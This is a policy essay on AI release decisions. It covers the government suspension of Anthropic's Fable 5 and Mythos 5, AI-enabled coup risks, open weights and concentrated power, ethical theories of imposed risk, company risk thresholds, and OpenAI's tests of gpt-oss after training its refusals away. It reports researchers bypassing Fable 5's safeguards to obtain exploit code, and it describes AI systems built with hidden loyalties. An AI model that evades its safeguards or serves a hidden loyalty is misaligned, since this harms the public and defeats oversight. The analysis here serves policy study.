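The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, worries about the precedent that Anthropic set by restricting Mythos, because a less well-meaning company could use the same methods to control who gets AI and what answers they receive. Its example is the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June. If Anthropic's filters flagged a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry as risky, Anthropic passed it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. It also switched users it suspected of distillation to the weaker model, but didn't tell them. Researchers protested, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Customers who can go elsewhere evidently have some influence over a developer, but Anthropic could have refused to make the change.

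### How Americans and foreigners lost Claude Fable 5

A day after that apology, everyone lost access to Fable 5. S&P Global (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern.

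The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the bypass added almost no risk.

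Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, defended the order before a congressional committee in July. S&P Global quotes him as saying that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that another part of the Commerce Department does such evaluations, and that the order had not needed a review by other departments. Anthropic says that researchers from the department's own testing centre consider the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of the experts' views, and users who lost the model had no way to check it.

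On 26 June the department allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, but Anthropic and *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* both say that the department lifted the controls. The article also reports that Lutnick, in his letter of 30 June, said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. The company also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often too.

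Customers could still use Anthropic's other models throughout, so most were probably only inconvenienced. The effect on other developers may matter more. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow this process. This is close to what Pettit means by domination, because companies have reason to obey even if the bureau never uses those tools again.

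The Stimson Center also worries that officials could use safety measures to discipline companies they dislike. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, after a failed contract renegotiation. The lawsuit doesn't show that the order was a punishment, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the reasons for the order weren't published.

Still, a power to suspend a model quickly is worth having. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to unlock everything Mythos 5 could do, the government would have been right to act the same day. It could not have done so if the weights had been public. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Like the signatories of the open letter, Anthropic objected to a restriction based on weak evidence, but it wanted better rules for restricting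 models, whereas they mostly want fewer restrictions. Constantin (2026) is therefore only half right to argue, in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, that the company was making the letter's case on its own behalf.

### Exclusive access and coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a much graver danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People trying to seize a country have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them can stop a coup by refusing. Advanced AI could do their work. A president might replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company might build a hidden loyalty to himself into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people in a company or government might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use them to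 take control.

Wider access most directly addresses the problem of exclusive access, but publishing a model may help less than it seems. A developer's staff can use a new model before outsiders know it exists, so releasing an older model's weights doesn't remove the developer's lead. A lead of a few months may not matter much while progress is steady, but it could be decisive if AI starts to accelerate AI research.

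Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend something narrower than publication. They want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent institutions, forbid uses that would help someone seize power, and have auditors check those systems for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Their paper explains how such a coup could happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely one is. The systems it describes would outperform people at most of the work a coup requires.

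### What open weights leave in the same hands

Zuckerberg's argument assumes that people who get a model also gain power. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* questions this. It criticises both the open letter and the employees' statement about slowing AI research, which it says could make the leading companies indispensable to writing the rules meant to restrain them. It argues that open weights give the public a corporate product but no ownership of the data, chips and data centres behind it. Nvidia, which leads the market for AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead in cloud computing, all signed the open letter.

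A university with the 64 processors that Kimi K3 needs can run one copy, while a company with 64,000 can run a thousand. One copy lets the university study the model, keep its data private and carry on working if a host cuts it off. But the university can't match the company at anything that depends on scale, such as searching a million programs for flaws.

The university also cannot easily make the next model. In a note to his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that people with an open-weight model can use it but not improve on it, because they lack the means to be their own frontier laboratory. Someone who has this year's model therefore still depends on a company to publish the next one. A company can change its mind about publishing, as users of Meta's models have already seen.

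People who use AI through a consumer service also depend on the company that runs it. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's policies allow it to train AI on nearly every interaction people have with its service, though it recently added an incognito mode. A user who gets a capable assistant this way may also be giving Meta a detailed record of what she asks it.

Open weights can even strengthen those who already have power. Truthout points out that governments and corporations hold the records, specialists and data centres needed to turn a published model into a system for monitoring and classifying people. A company hosting a model can refuse to serve a secret police force, but nobody can stop the police from running weights they have downloaded. In a country with such a force, giving everyone the same model might increase the government's power over its citizens more than their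 power over it.

### Sharing control without sharing the weights

Legislators could let officials keep the power to suspend a model immediately but hold them accountable for using it, for example by requiring them to give reasons within a week and letting a court end the suspension. Judges and evaluators could review in private any evidence that would teach attackers how to get past a safeguard. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. His concern is whether anyone can check the officials. Kessler told another member that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", which may be true but doesn't address that concern.

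Independent rules could also determine who qualifies for a restricted model. Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. When Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, his letter listed them, according to Reddie (2026). A small hospital that neither Anthropic nor Lutnick thought of has no obvious way to appeal. A separate body could publish its criteria, decide within a fixed time and hear appeals, although companies or officials might come to control that body too. Axios reports that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. The board will restrain Meta only if Meta's managers can't ignore or replace it.

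Competition rules would help by making it easier for customers to leave a host. Regulators could require hosts to let customers take their records to a rival, and could stop cloud companies from favouring their own models. Governments could also pay for computing power that universities and small firms can use, as the open letter recommends. But competition between American hosts doesn't protect a customer abroad if the US government can restrict all of those hosts. The Stimson Center expects some countries to respond by turning to Chinese models.

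All these measures need courts, regulators or legislatures that work. Where those institutions don't work, a model on a person's own computer may be the only one that nobody can take away. That is a good reason to publish models that lack catastrophic abilities, including some that a cautious government would prefer to control.

### Whether concentration is worse than misuse

Suppose that withholding a model's weights lowers the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse by m but raises the chance that somebody seizes lasting power by c. If M and C stand for the harm each would do, then on these two dangers alone withholding does more harm than good when

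c × C > m × M.

Suppose, using invented figures, that withholding the weights cuts the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 30 million people from 0.3% to 0.1%, preventing 60,000 expected deaths a year. Someone who thinks a lasting dictatorship would be as bad as 300 million deaths should oppose withholding if it raises the yearly chance of one by more than 0.02 percentage points. For someone who thinks it would be as bad as 30 million deaths, the threshold is 0.2 points.

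Nobody can measure c to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Researchers can test whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, but they can't run experiments on coups. People also disagree about how many deaths would be as bad as a loss of freedom, and evidence about AI won't settle that. The two dangers also affect each other. A terrible attack could persuade the public to accept emergency powers, and the few people with exclusive access could misuse the model themselves.

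Concentration would nevertheless look like the greater danger if the holders of the best systems pulled further ahead of everyone else, used those systems against rivals or critics, and kept courts and auditors from finding out. It would also look like the greater danger if tests showed that a restriction keeps little from attackers, which is true of the order against Fable 5 if Anthropic's account is accurate. Open-weight models still lag by a matter of months, which suggests that exclusive access to any released capability is short, but outsiders can't see how far ahead the unreleased models are.

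Even strong evidence of this kind would not always justify publishing the weights. If a model could help someone make a contagious virus, laboratories in several countries could each use it under a different authority, so that no single company or government controlled all access. The laboratories and their supervisors would still have some power, but far less than a single holder would, and the model would not be available to everyone who wanted to make a virus.

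## Whether risk may be imposed on people who did not agree to it

A dangerous model puts people at risk whether one company holds it, several laboratories share it or anyone can download it. Few of those people will have agreed to the risk, and many will never use the model. Comparing the total deaths under each policy, as in the choice between an epidemic and a dictatorship, doesn't settle whether it is fair to endanger one person for someone else's benefit. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using older examples, such as poisons, cars, factories and vaccines.

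### Mill on the sale of poisons

John Stuart Mill discussed the sale of poisons in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought a government would be right to ban poison if people only ever bought it to commit murder. But people also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would prevent those uses too. Mill was wary of crime prevention in general, because almost any freedom could make some crime easier.

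He therefore looked for precautions that put little burden on honest buyers. A government may require a warning label, since any buyer must want to know that the bottle contains poison. It should not require a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. But it may require the seller to record the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose, and to have a witness present if there is no prescription. This would hardly trouble an honest buyer but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

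A company that hosts a model can keep a register of this kind. For open weights, the register would be useless after the first download, because anyone who has the weights can copy them and pass them on. A register also deters only people who fear arrest. It is a reasonable safeguard against a poisoner who could kill a few people and wants to get away with it, but not against someone whose first crime could kill a million.

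Mill would let an adult cross a dangerous bridge once somebody had warned him, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk to himself. Selling poison, however, can endanger a poisoner's neighbours, who did not choose that risk. Mill does not say how much danger they must accept so that honest buyers can get poison.

### Adding up gains and losses

One way to judge a risk is by its expected value, which adds up everyone's gains and losses, each weighted by its probability. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains that this often works because, when there are many accidents, the actual number of deaths comes close to the expected number. If 400 people a year would die on a region's roads without compulsory seat belts and 300 with them, a government that minimises expected deaths will make seat belts compulsory and save about 100 people a year.

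Good and bad outcomes don't average out for rare disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths has a lower expected toll than a 1 in 10 chance of one death (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody can know in advance which will kill fewer people. Choosing the lower expected toll in many decisions helps the outcomes average out, though Hansson points out that no number of decisions could average out a nuclear war.

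Expected value also ignores who bears the risk. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and venting the gas means 10, so expected value favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse, because it would be unfair to sacrifice one man. A more ordinary case is a Swedish factory that makes the country as a whole better off while its pollution harms the people next door. The total gain doesn't resolve the neighbours' objection, because they bear all of the danger and get little of the money.

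### A right not to be put at risk

The neighbours might claim a right not to be endangered without their agreement. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm could violate such a right. If any chance at all is enough, nobody may drive near other people. Steigleder similarly warns in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict what anyone could do.

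An obvious repair is to limit the right to risks above some probability, such as 1 in 100,000. Nozick objected that a thief violates your rights by taking even a penny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that a tradition that recognises no minimum harm has no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, tries to solve the problem by rethinking risk itself, to include how normal a harm would be as well as how probable it is.

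Nozick's objection is a good reason to think that we can't derive the limit on imposed risk from the idea of a right alone, but it doesn't show that every limit is arbitrary. People who all need to drive, cook and heat their homes have good reason to allow each other small risks, and the limit could depend on what they get in return.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject on their own behalf. This test doesn't add up harms and benefits across people or treat rights as absolute. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates it with a choice between saving Ann's life and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Ann has much more at stake than anyone with a headache, so we should save her. A million headaches don't add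 up to a stronger objection, because nobody suffers all of them.

With risks, it is less clear what each person may object to. Rüger illustrates this with a case from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but permanently paralyse one leg of each child. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children would die.

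Frick defends *ex ante* contractualism, which judges each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose life in full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The risky vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to her, which is more than 8, so it is the better choice for her. The same reasoning applies to every other child. A doctor who chose it could honestly tell each parent that she did what was best for their child.

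*Ex post* contractualism, which Scanlon originally held, judges a choice by the outcomes people will actually face. With a million children, the risky vaccine is practically certain to fail at least one, who loses far more than a child with a paralysed leg. So on this view the doctor should choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg. Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his position and credits an early version of Frick's article.

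The ex ante answer is more attractive in this case, but Rüger shows that it can depend strangely on ignorance. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 made of thick glass and one of thin glass. He will either shoot at the thin box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the thick boxes and permanently scar the 25 people in them. If you can see that Zeta is in the thin box, you should save her under both versions of contractualism. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and that life with the scars is worth 9.5 out of 10. Each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the thin box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualists must therefore let him kill the person in the thin box, though the only change is that nobody can see who it is.

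A developer that publishes a dangerous model is in a similar position, since it never knows who the victims will be. On the ex ante view, the release could be justified while the victims are unknown but become wrong if somebody learned their names. That is hard to accept, because a developer would then have less to justify the less it knew about its victims.

According to Rüger, Frick admits that his view sometimes goes too far. It favours rescuing one trapped miner over spending the same money to cut other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%, because the trapped miner has more to lose than any of them. With 1,000 other miners, choosing the rescue would mean about 20 more deaths among them, and Frick would then let other principles, such as people's total well-being, override that choice. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, also thinks ex ante contractualism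 may not be a complete ethics of risk.

The ex post version, by contrast, forbids too much. Almost any public project, from a road to a vaccination campaign, will kill somebody, and that death would be grounds for objecting to it. Aaron James describes the dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Judging policies by their outcomes makes most of them hard to justify, while judging them by expectations makes contractualism hard to distinguish from adding up harms and benefits. Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) is more pessimistic. It argues that many of the proposed alternatives to aggregation are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* tries to combine the two versions by counting both the harms people suffer and the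 risks they live under.

### One chance in a million for eight billion people

Suppose a technology gives each of the world's 8 billion people a one in a million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 8,000. If the risks are independent, the deaths will be scattered around the world and will almost certainly number between 7,600 and 8,400. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths would be the same if there were instead a one in a million chance that everyone dies together, with no deaths otherwise.

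To compare the theories, suppose also that the technology is worth $20 to each person and that a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the top of Greenblatt's range. A one-in-a-million risk of death then costs each person $10. In total, people gain $160 billion and lose an expected $80 billion.

| View | The deaths are scattered | Everyone dies or nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Permissible | Permissible |
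| Strict right against risk | Wrong | Wrong |
| Right against risks above 1 in 100,000 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Ex ante contractualism | Permissible | Permissible |
| Ex post contractualism, ignoring probability | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ex post contractualism, allowing for probability | Wrong | Permissible |

The last two rows reflect a disagreement among ex post contractualists. Zameska describes a version that counts an outcome in full however improbable it is, so somebody who would die for other people's $20 can reject the technology in either case. Rüger thinks ex post contractualists can take the probability of the outcome into account. If they discount objections in proportion to it, scattered deaths from accidents are still unacceptable, because somebody is certain to die. But the gamble with everyone's life is allowed, because the chance that anyone dies is one in a million, which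 shrinks the strongest objection to $10, less than the $20 benefit.

Many people would say the reverse, but none of the six rows supports that view. However, the calculation leaves out future generations, who would never live if everyone died, so the loss could be much greater than 8 billion separate deaths. With these figures, someone who goes by expected value should reject the gamble if human extinction is more than twice as bad as those deaths.

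Contractualists can't easily make that argument, since people who never exist can't object. But a living person could object that, besides her own life, she would lose her children and everything she hoped would outlast her. If that makes the disaster more than twice as bad for her as her death alone, her risk costs more than $20, and the ex ante version of contractualism forbids the gamble too.

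### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks when other considerations can override it. A benefit to somebody else isn't enough, as the example of the factory's neighbours shows. Requiring each risky act to benefit the person it endangers would be too strict, because a stranger's car journey does nothing for her. But she does benefit if everyone, including her, is allowed to drive. People can also exchange different risks. For example, I might live near a factory that makes products you use, while you live near one that makes products I use.

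Such an exchange can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous jobs and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore concludes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless the exposure is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Now suppose that the technology's users are 300 million people in one country, but it could harm people anywhere. The users share the whole $160 billion, about $533 each, and everyone in the world still bears a risk valued at $10. The total is unchanged, so the technology is still permissible by expected value. Ex ante contractualists agree, because a user who had to give it up would lose over $500, which gives her a stronger objection than an outsider who bears a $10 risk. The technology is wrong under Hansson's condition, because the other 7.7 billion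 people bear a risk and get nothing in return.

The users could compensate the outsiders and still gain. Paying every outsider $10 would cost $77 billion, less than half of what the users gain, but it would only cancel the outsiders' loss. A fair share would have to be larger. If everyone received $20, everyone would be $10 better off after allowing for the risk. In practice, the users' country might pay for vaccine factories abroad, which would also reduce the danger, or give poor countries cheap hosted access. Hansson's condition is met only if somebody actually shares the gains, whereas expected-value reasoning requires only that they be large enough to share.

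His condition is vague about how far the system extends. A developer could say that foreigners already benefit from its country's medicines and aircraft, so they should accept the risks from its models too. A system that broad would justify almost any risk. Judging every release separately would be too narrow, since it would revive the problem of the stranger's car journey. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether outsiders are better off with a general policy of releasing such models than without it.

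For most technologies, a fair system also compensates people who are harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. That is a serious weakness, because someone who accepted a reasonable risk and was harmed may still need medical care that those who benefited can afford. But nobody can compensate the dead, and after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay. For dangers like these, a system can be fair only if it makes the disaster very unlikely.

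### Whether a public decision can replace consent

Users can decide for themselves whether to accept a risk, and Mill's advice to warn adults and then leave them alone works well for risks that fall only on them. For risks that fall on other people, Hansson points out that requiring actual consent gives each person a veto. Neighbours could stop each other from burning coal or driving, and any one person could block a technology that put all 8 billion people at risk.

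Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know what position in society they would have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible, whereas John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest expected value. On Harsanyi's view, they would accept 8,000 scattered deaths for a large enough total gain, but on Rawls's view they might refuse, if being one of the 8,000 counts as a position. Philosophers who take this approach can therefore still disagree about whether a large total gain justifies the deaths.

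A vote is more practical than getting everyone's consent, but it isn't the same thing. A woman who votes against a higher speed limit and loses has not agreed to the extra danger. She can still accept the decision as fair because she had a vote, the people who outvoted her face the same danger, and she can campaign to lower the limit again.

Publishing a dangerous model's weights removes the chance to reverse the decision, because no later parliament can recall them. People in other countries also have no vote. Even if everyone in the users' country voted to accept the risk, 300 million people would be imposing it on the other 7.7 billion. An international agreement would be better, but a dictator's signature is poor evidence of what his subjects would accept, and giving every government a veto would bring back, on a smaller scale, the stalemate caused by requiring everyone's consent.

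A public decision is a reasonable substitute for consent when the people who make it share the danger and can change their minds. If either condition is missing, they need a stronger justification, such as a much lower risk or a real share of the benefits for people who had no part in the decision. A company that decides alone has the weakest claim to speak for the people it endangers.

Defenders of wide access can object that the people who would have benefited from a model didn't agree to its restriction either. Some of them may die for lack of a medicine it would have helped discover, and a government that bans the model owes them a justification too. But a right to stop others from endangering you is different from a right to be given whatever might help you. A developer that keeps its own model private violates only the second, if there is such a right. Neither the people a model would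 endanger nor the people it would help should have a veto over whether it is released.

### What "many" and "significant" mean

Someone who holds that a technology should not "expose many people to significant risk" needs to say how the number of people and the size of the risk matter. If we judge by expected value, a larger number of people can offset a smaller risk to each. A one in a million risk to 8 billion people is as bad as a one in 1,000 risk to 8 million, and either is significant if the expected harm exceeds the benefit. If people have a strict right not to be put at risk without their agreement, any risk is significant, even to one person. If the right only rules out risks above some limit, a risk is significant when it exceeds that limit, however many people face it.

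For an ex ante contractualist, a risk is significant if it gives someone a stronger objection than anybody has to going without the technology. The number of people affected hardly matters, except when the objections are equally strong or when, as Frick allows, concern for total well-being takes precedence. On the ex post view, the number matters because a tiny risk to enough people makes it nearly certain that somebody will suffer the harm. James similarly argues that a driving risk too small for one driver to consider may still matter to a regulator who makes rules for everyone.

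Hansson's condition protects each person separately, so a risk to one village can be as wrong as a risk to a continent. A risk is significant when the person exposed to it gets too little in return. This is the best reading for ordinary harms, because it explains why people may drive past a stranger's house but a factory may not poison its neighbours for the country's profit.

It is less useful for disasters that could kill millions, because offering people $20 or a cheaper medicine doesn't make it fair to gamble with a whole population. For those disasters, "many" should refer to the number of people who could die together, and "significant" to a stated probability above which no benefit justifies the risk. Regulators have set such limits for other dangers, commonly capping an individual's risk of death at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. But the gamble with 8 billion lives falls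 within even the stricter limit, so the size of the disaster must be limited as well as each person's risk.

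## How risk thresholds decide what is released, and to whom

A limit on the probability of a disaster protects people only if somebody applies it before releasing a dangerous model. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it. They could define a threshold by the probability of harm or by what a model can do, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that companies were mostly choosing the latter.

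### From a disaster to a decision

Developers who use thresholds reason in five steps. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), version 2 of its rules, applies these steps to hacking as follows.

1. *Name an outcome to avoid.* Meta wants to prevent AI from making it much easier or cheaper to launch a cyberattack that kills many people or causes large financial losses.
2. *Describe how it could come about.* In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system breaks into an organisation with ordinary security, moves through its network, and steals its secrets or holds them to ransom. It does this for much less money or time than attackers would need without advanced AI.
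3. *Set a level.* Meta rates a model "High" if releasing it could substantially contribute to such a scenario.
4. *Measure the model.* Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten tries at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta rates it "Moderate or lower". Otherwise Meta treats it as High until it has tried harder tasks, such as taking over a realistic company network without setting off an alarm.
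5. *Decide.* Meta can release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or stop.

A mistake at an early step carries through to the decision. A scenario that nobody thinks of doesn't get tested, and Meta admits that it can't claim to have anticipated them all. The test also has to match the form of release. Meta says that before it publishes a model's weights, it will train the model further in the dangerous field to see how capable an attacker could make it.

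### Limits on risk and limits on ability

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might refuse to raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold limits what a model can be able to do without further safeguards, such as guiding someone through acquiring a biological weapon. Capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get it, and how well prepared everyone else is.

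Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Many regulators use the 1 in a million figure, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. Between two such limits, British operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

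Regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and these limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British regulators consider a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable when dangerous substances are being transported. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times stricter. So AI developers can copy the method of setting limits from other industries, but regulators have not agreed on a number.

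There have been few serious AI accidents, so risk estimates depend on modeling and expert opinion. Companies know what their systems can do, while governments know more about who might attack and which targets are weak. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that a company state how much risk it would accept, work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and then rely mainly on tests for those abilities.

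Using risk thresholds is better than setting capability thresholds alone. A 2024 paper found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause a disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was. A company that works this way may restrict a model that few attackers could use. It may also accept far more risk from hacking than from biology without noticing, because it doesn't measure the two on the same scale.

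### When a limit blocks a release that would do good

Suppose again that each user gains $100 a year and has a one in a hundred billion chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 per user. Suppose also that the total chance of a catastrophe must not exceed 0.1% a year, because people who never agreed to the risk would share it. The last row of the table shows a more dangerous technology, with a one in a billion chance of misuse per user.

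| Users | Chance of misuse per user | Total yearly risk | Total gain | Expected harm | Within the limit? | More gain than harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1% | $100 billion | $10 billion | No | Yes |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | Yes | No |

Both of the first two releases pass a cost-benefit test, and the larger one has the greater net benefit. The limit allows release to 100 million users but not to a billion. The other 900 million people would have gained $90 billion and added $9 billion of expected harm, so excluding them costs a net $81 billion a year.

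Anyone who defends the limit has to accept that loss, and the best reason to accept it is that the misuse estimate may be badly wrong. If the true probability is 20 times higher, the expected harm is $200 per user, and both releases do more harm than good. But the yearly risk is then 2% with 100 million users and 18% with a billion.

Meeting the limit isn't enough either, so a careful developer would apply both tests. In the last row, the more dangerous technology has only a million users and stays within 0.1%, but its expected harm is ten times its expected good.

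A limit also makes safeguards more valuable. Suppose a filter cut each user's chance of misuse tenfold without reducing the benefits. Without a limit, the filter would be worth $9 billion a year, which is the harm it would prevent among a billion users. With the limit, it would be worth $90 billion a year, because it would give the other 900 million people access.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot limit it to 100 million users or keep a filter in place. The 0.1% threshold is also lenient by the standards of other industries. It is ten times the level that British transport limits treat as unacceptable for an accident killing 1,000 people. That stricter level would allow only 10 million users.

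### What Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

Meta (2025) reserved its most serious level, "Critical", for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would have met this definition. In the 2026 version, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as its main standard, so a model now meets the standard if it is a material factor in the scenario. This test is stricter, though part of the definition of Critical still uses "uniquely enable".

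Meta also changed its label for High models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The practical difference may be small despite the new wording, because under the 2025 version staff already had to look for safeguards that would bring the risk down to Moderate.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could create unprecedented new ones. In biology, a High model could give real help to a novice making a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work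 itself if connected to the right equipment.

| Company and level | What puts a model there | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Meta 2025, High | It gives significant help towards a scenario but doesn't enable one | No release; reduce the risk to Moderate |
| Meta 2025, Critical | It uniquely enables a scenario, and safeguards can't prevent this | Stop development until adequate safeguards exist |
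| Meta 2026, High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to a scenario | Release only with safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower |
| Meta 2026, Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or releasing it could uniquely enable one that safeguards can't prevent | Continue only with safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower |
| OpenAI, High | It significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm | Release only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
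| OpenAI, Critical | It creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic likewise separates known chemical and biological weapons from new ones, which fall under its higher level, CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Whether a model reaches that level therefore depends a lot on how Anthropic interprets its own wording.

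The companies treat benefits differently. Meta promised in 2025 to consider both risks and benefits for models below Critical, and in 2026 it still says it considers both. It admits that measuring benefits involves subjective judgement. OpenAI mainly asks whether safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm enough, so under its rules a large benefit does not excuse a large risk. Benefits have some indirect influence, because OpenAI's safety advisers try to recommend the least disruptive measures that will work. Anthropic considered benefits when it restricted Mythos Preview, choosing recipients who could repair important software.

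Before releasing a tool, Meta and OpenAI don't require evidence that it will make users better off. Their thresholds cover only risk, so whoever chooses or buys the tool has to judge its benefits.

### gpt-oss, released with open weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a model called gpt-oss. Developers had often estimated the danger of such releases by counting how many unsafe requests the model refused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the wrong measure, because an attacker can train the refusals away. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained them away themselves to see how dangerous the model became.

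OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could improve gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in biology and hacking, and compared it with three Chinese open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High.

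In biology, the modified model scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others, and it generally scored higher than the Chinese models. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model that could search the web. In hacking, it scored lower than o3, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

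According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company released gpt-oss after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

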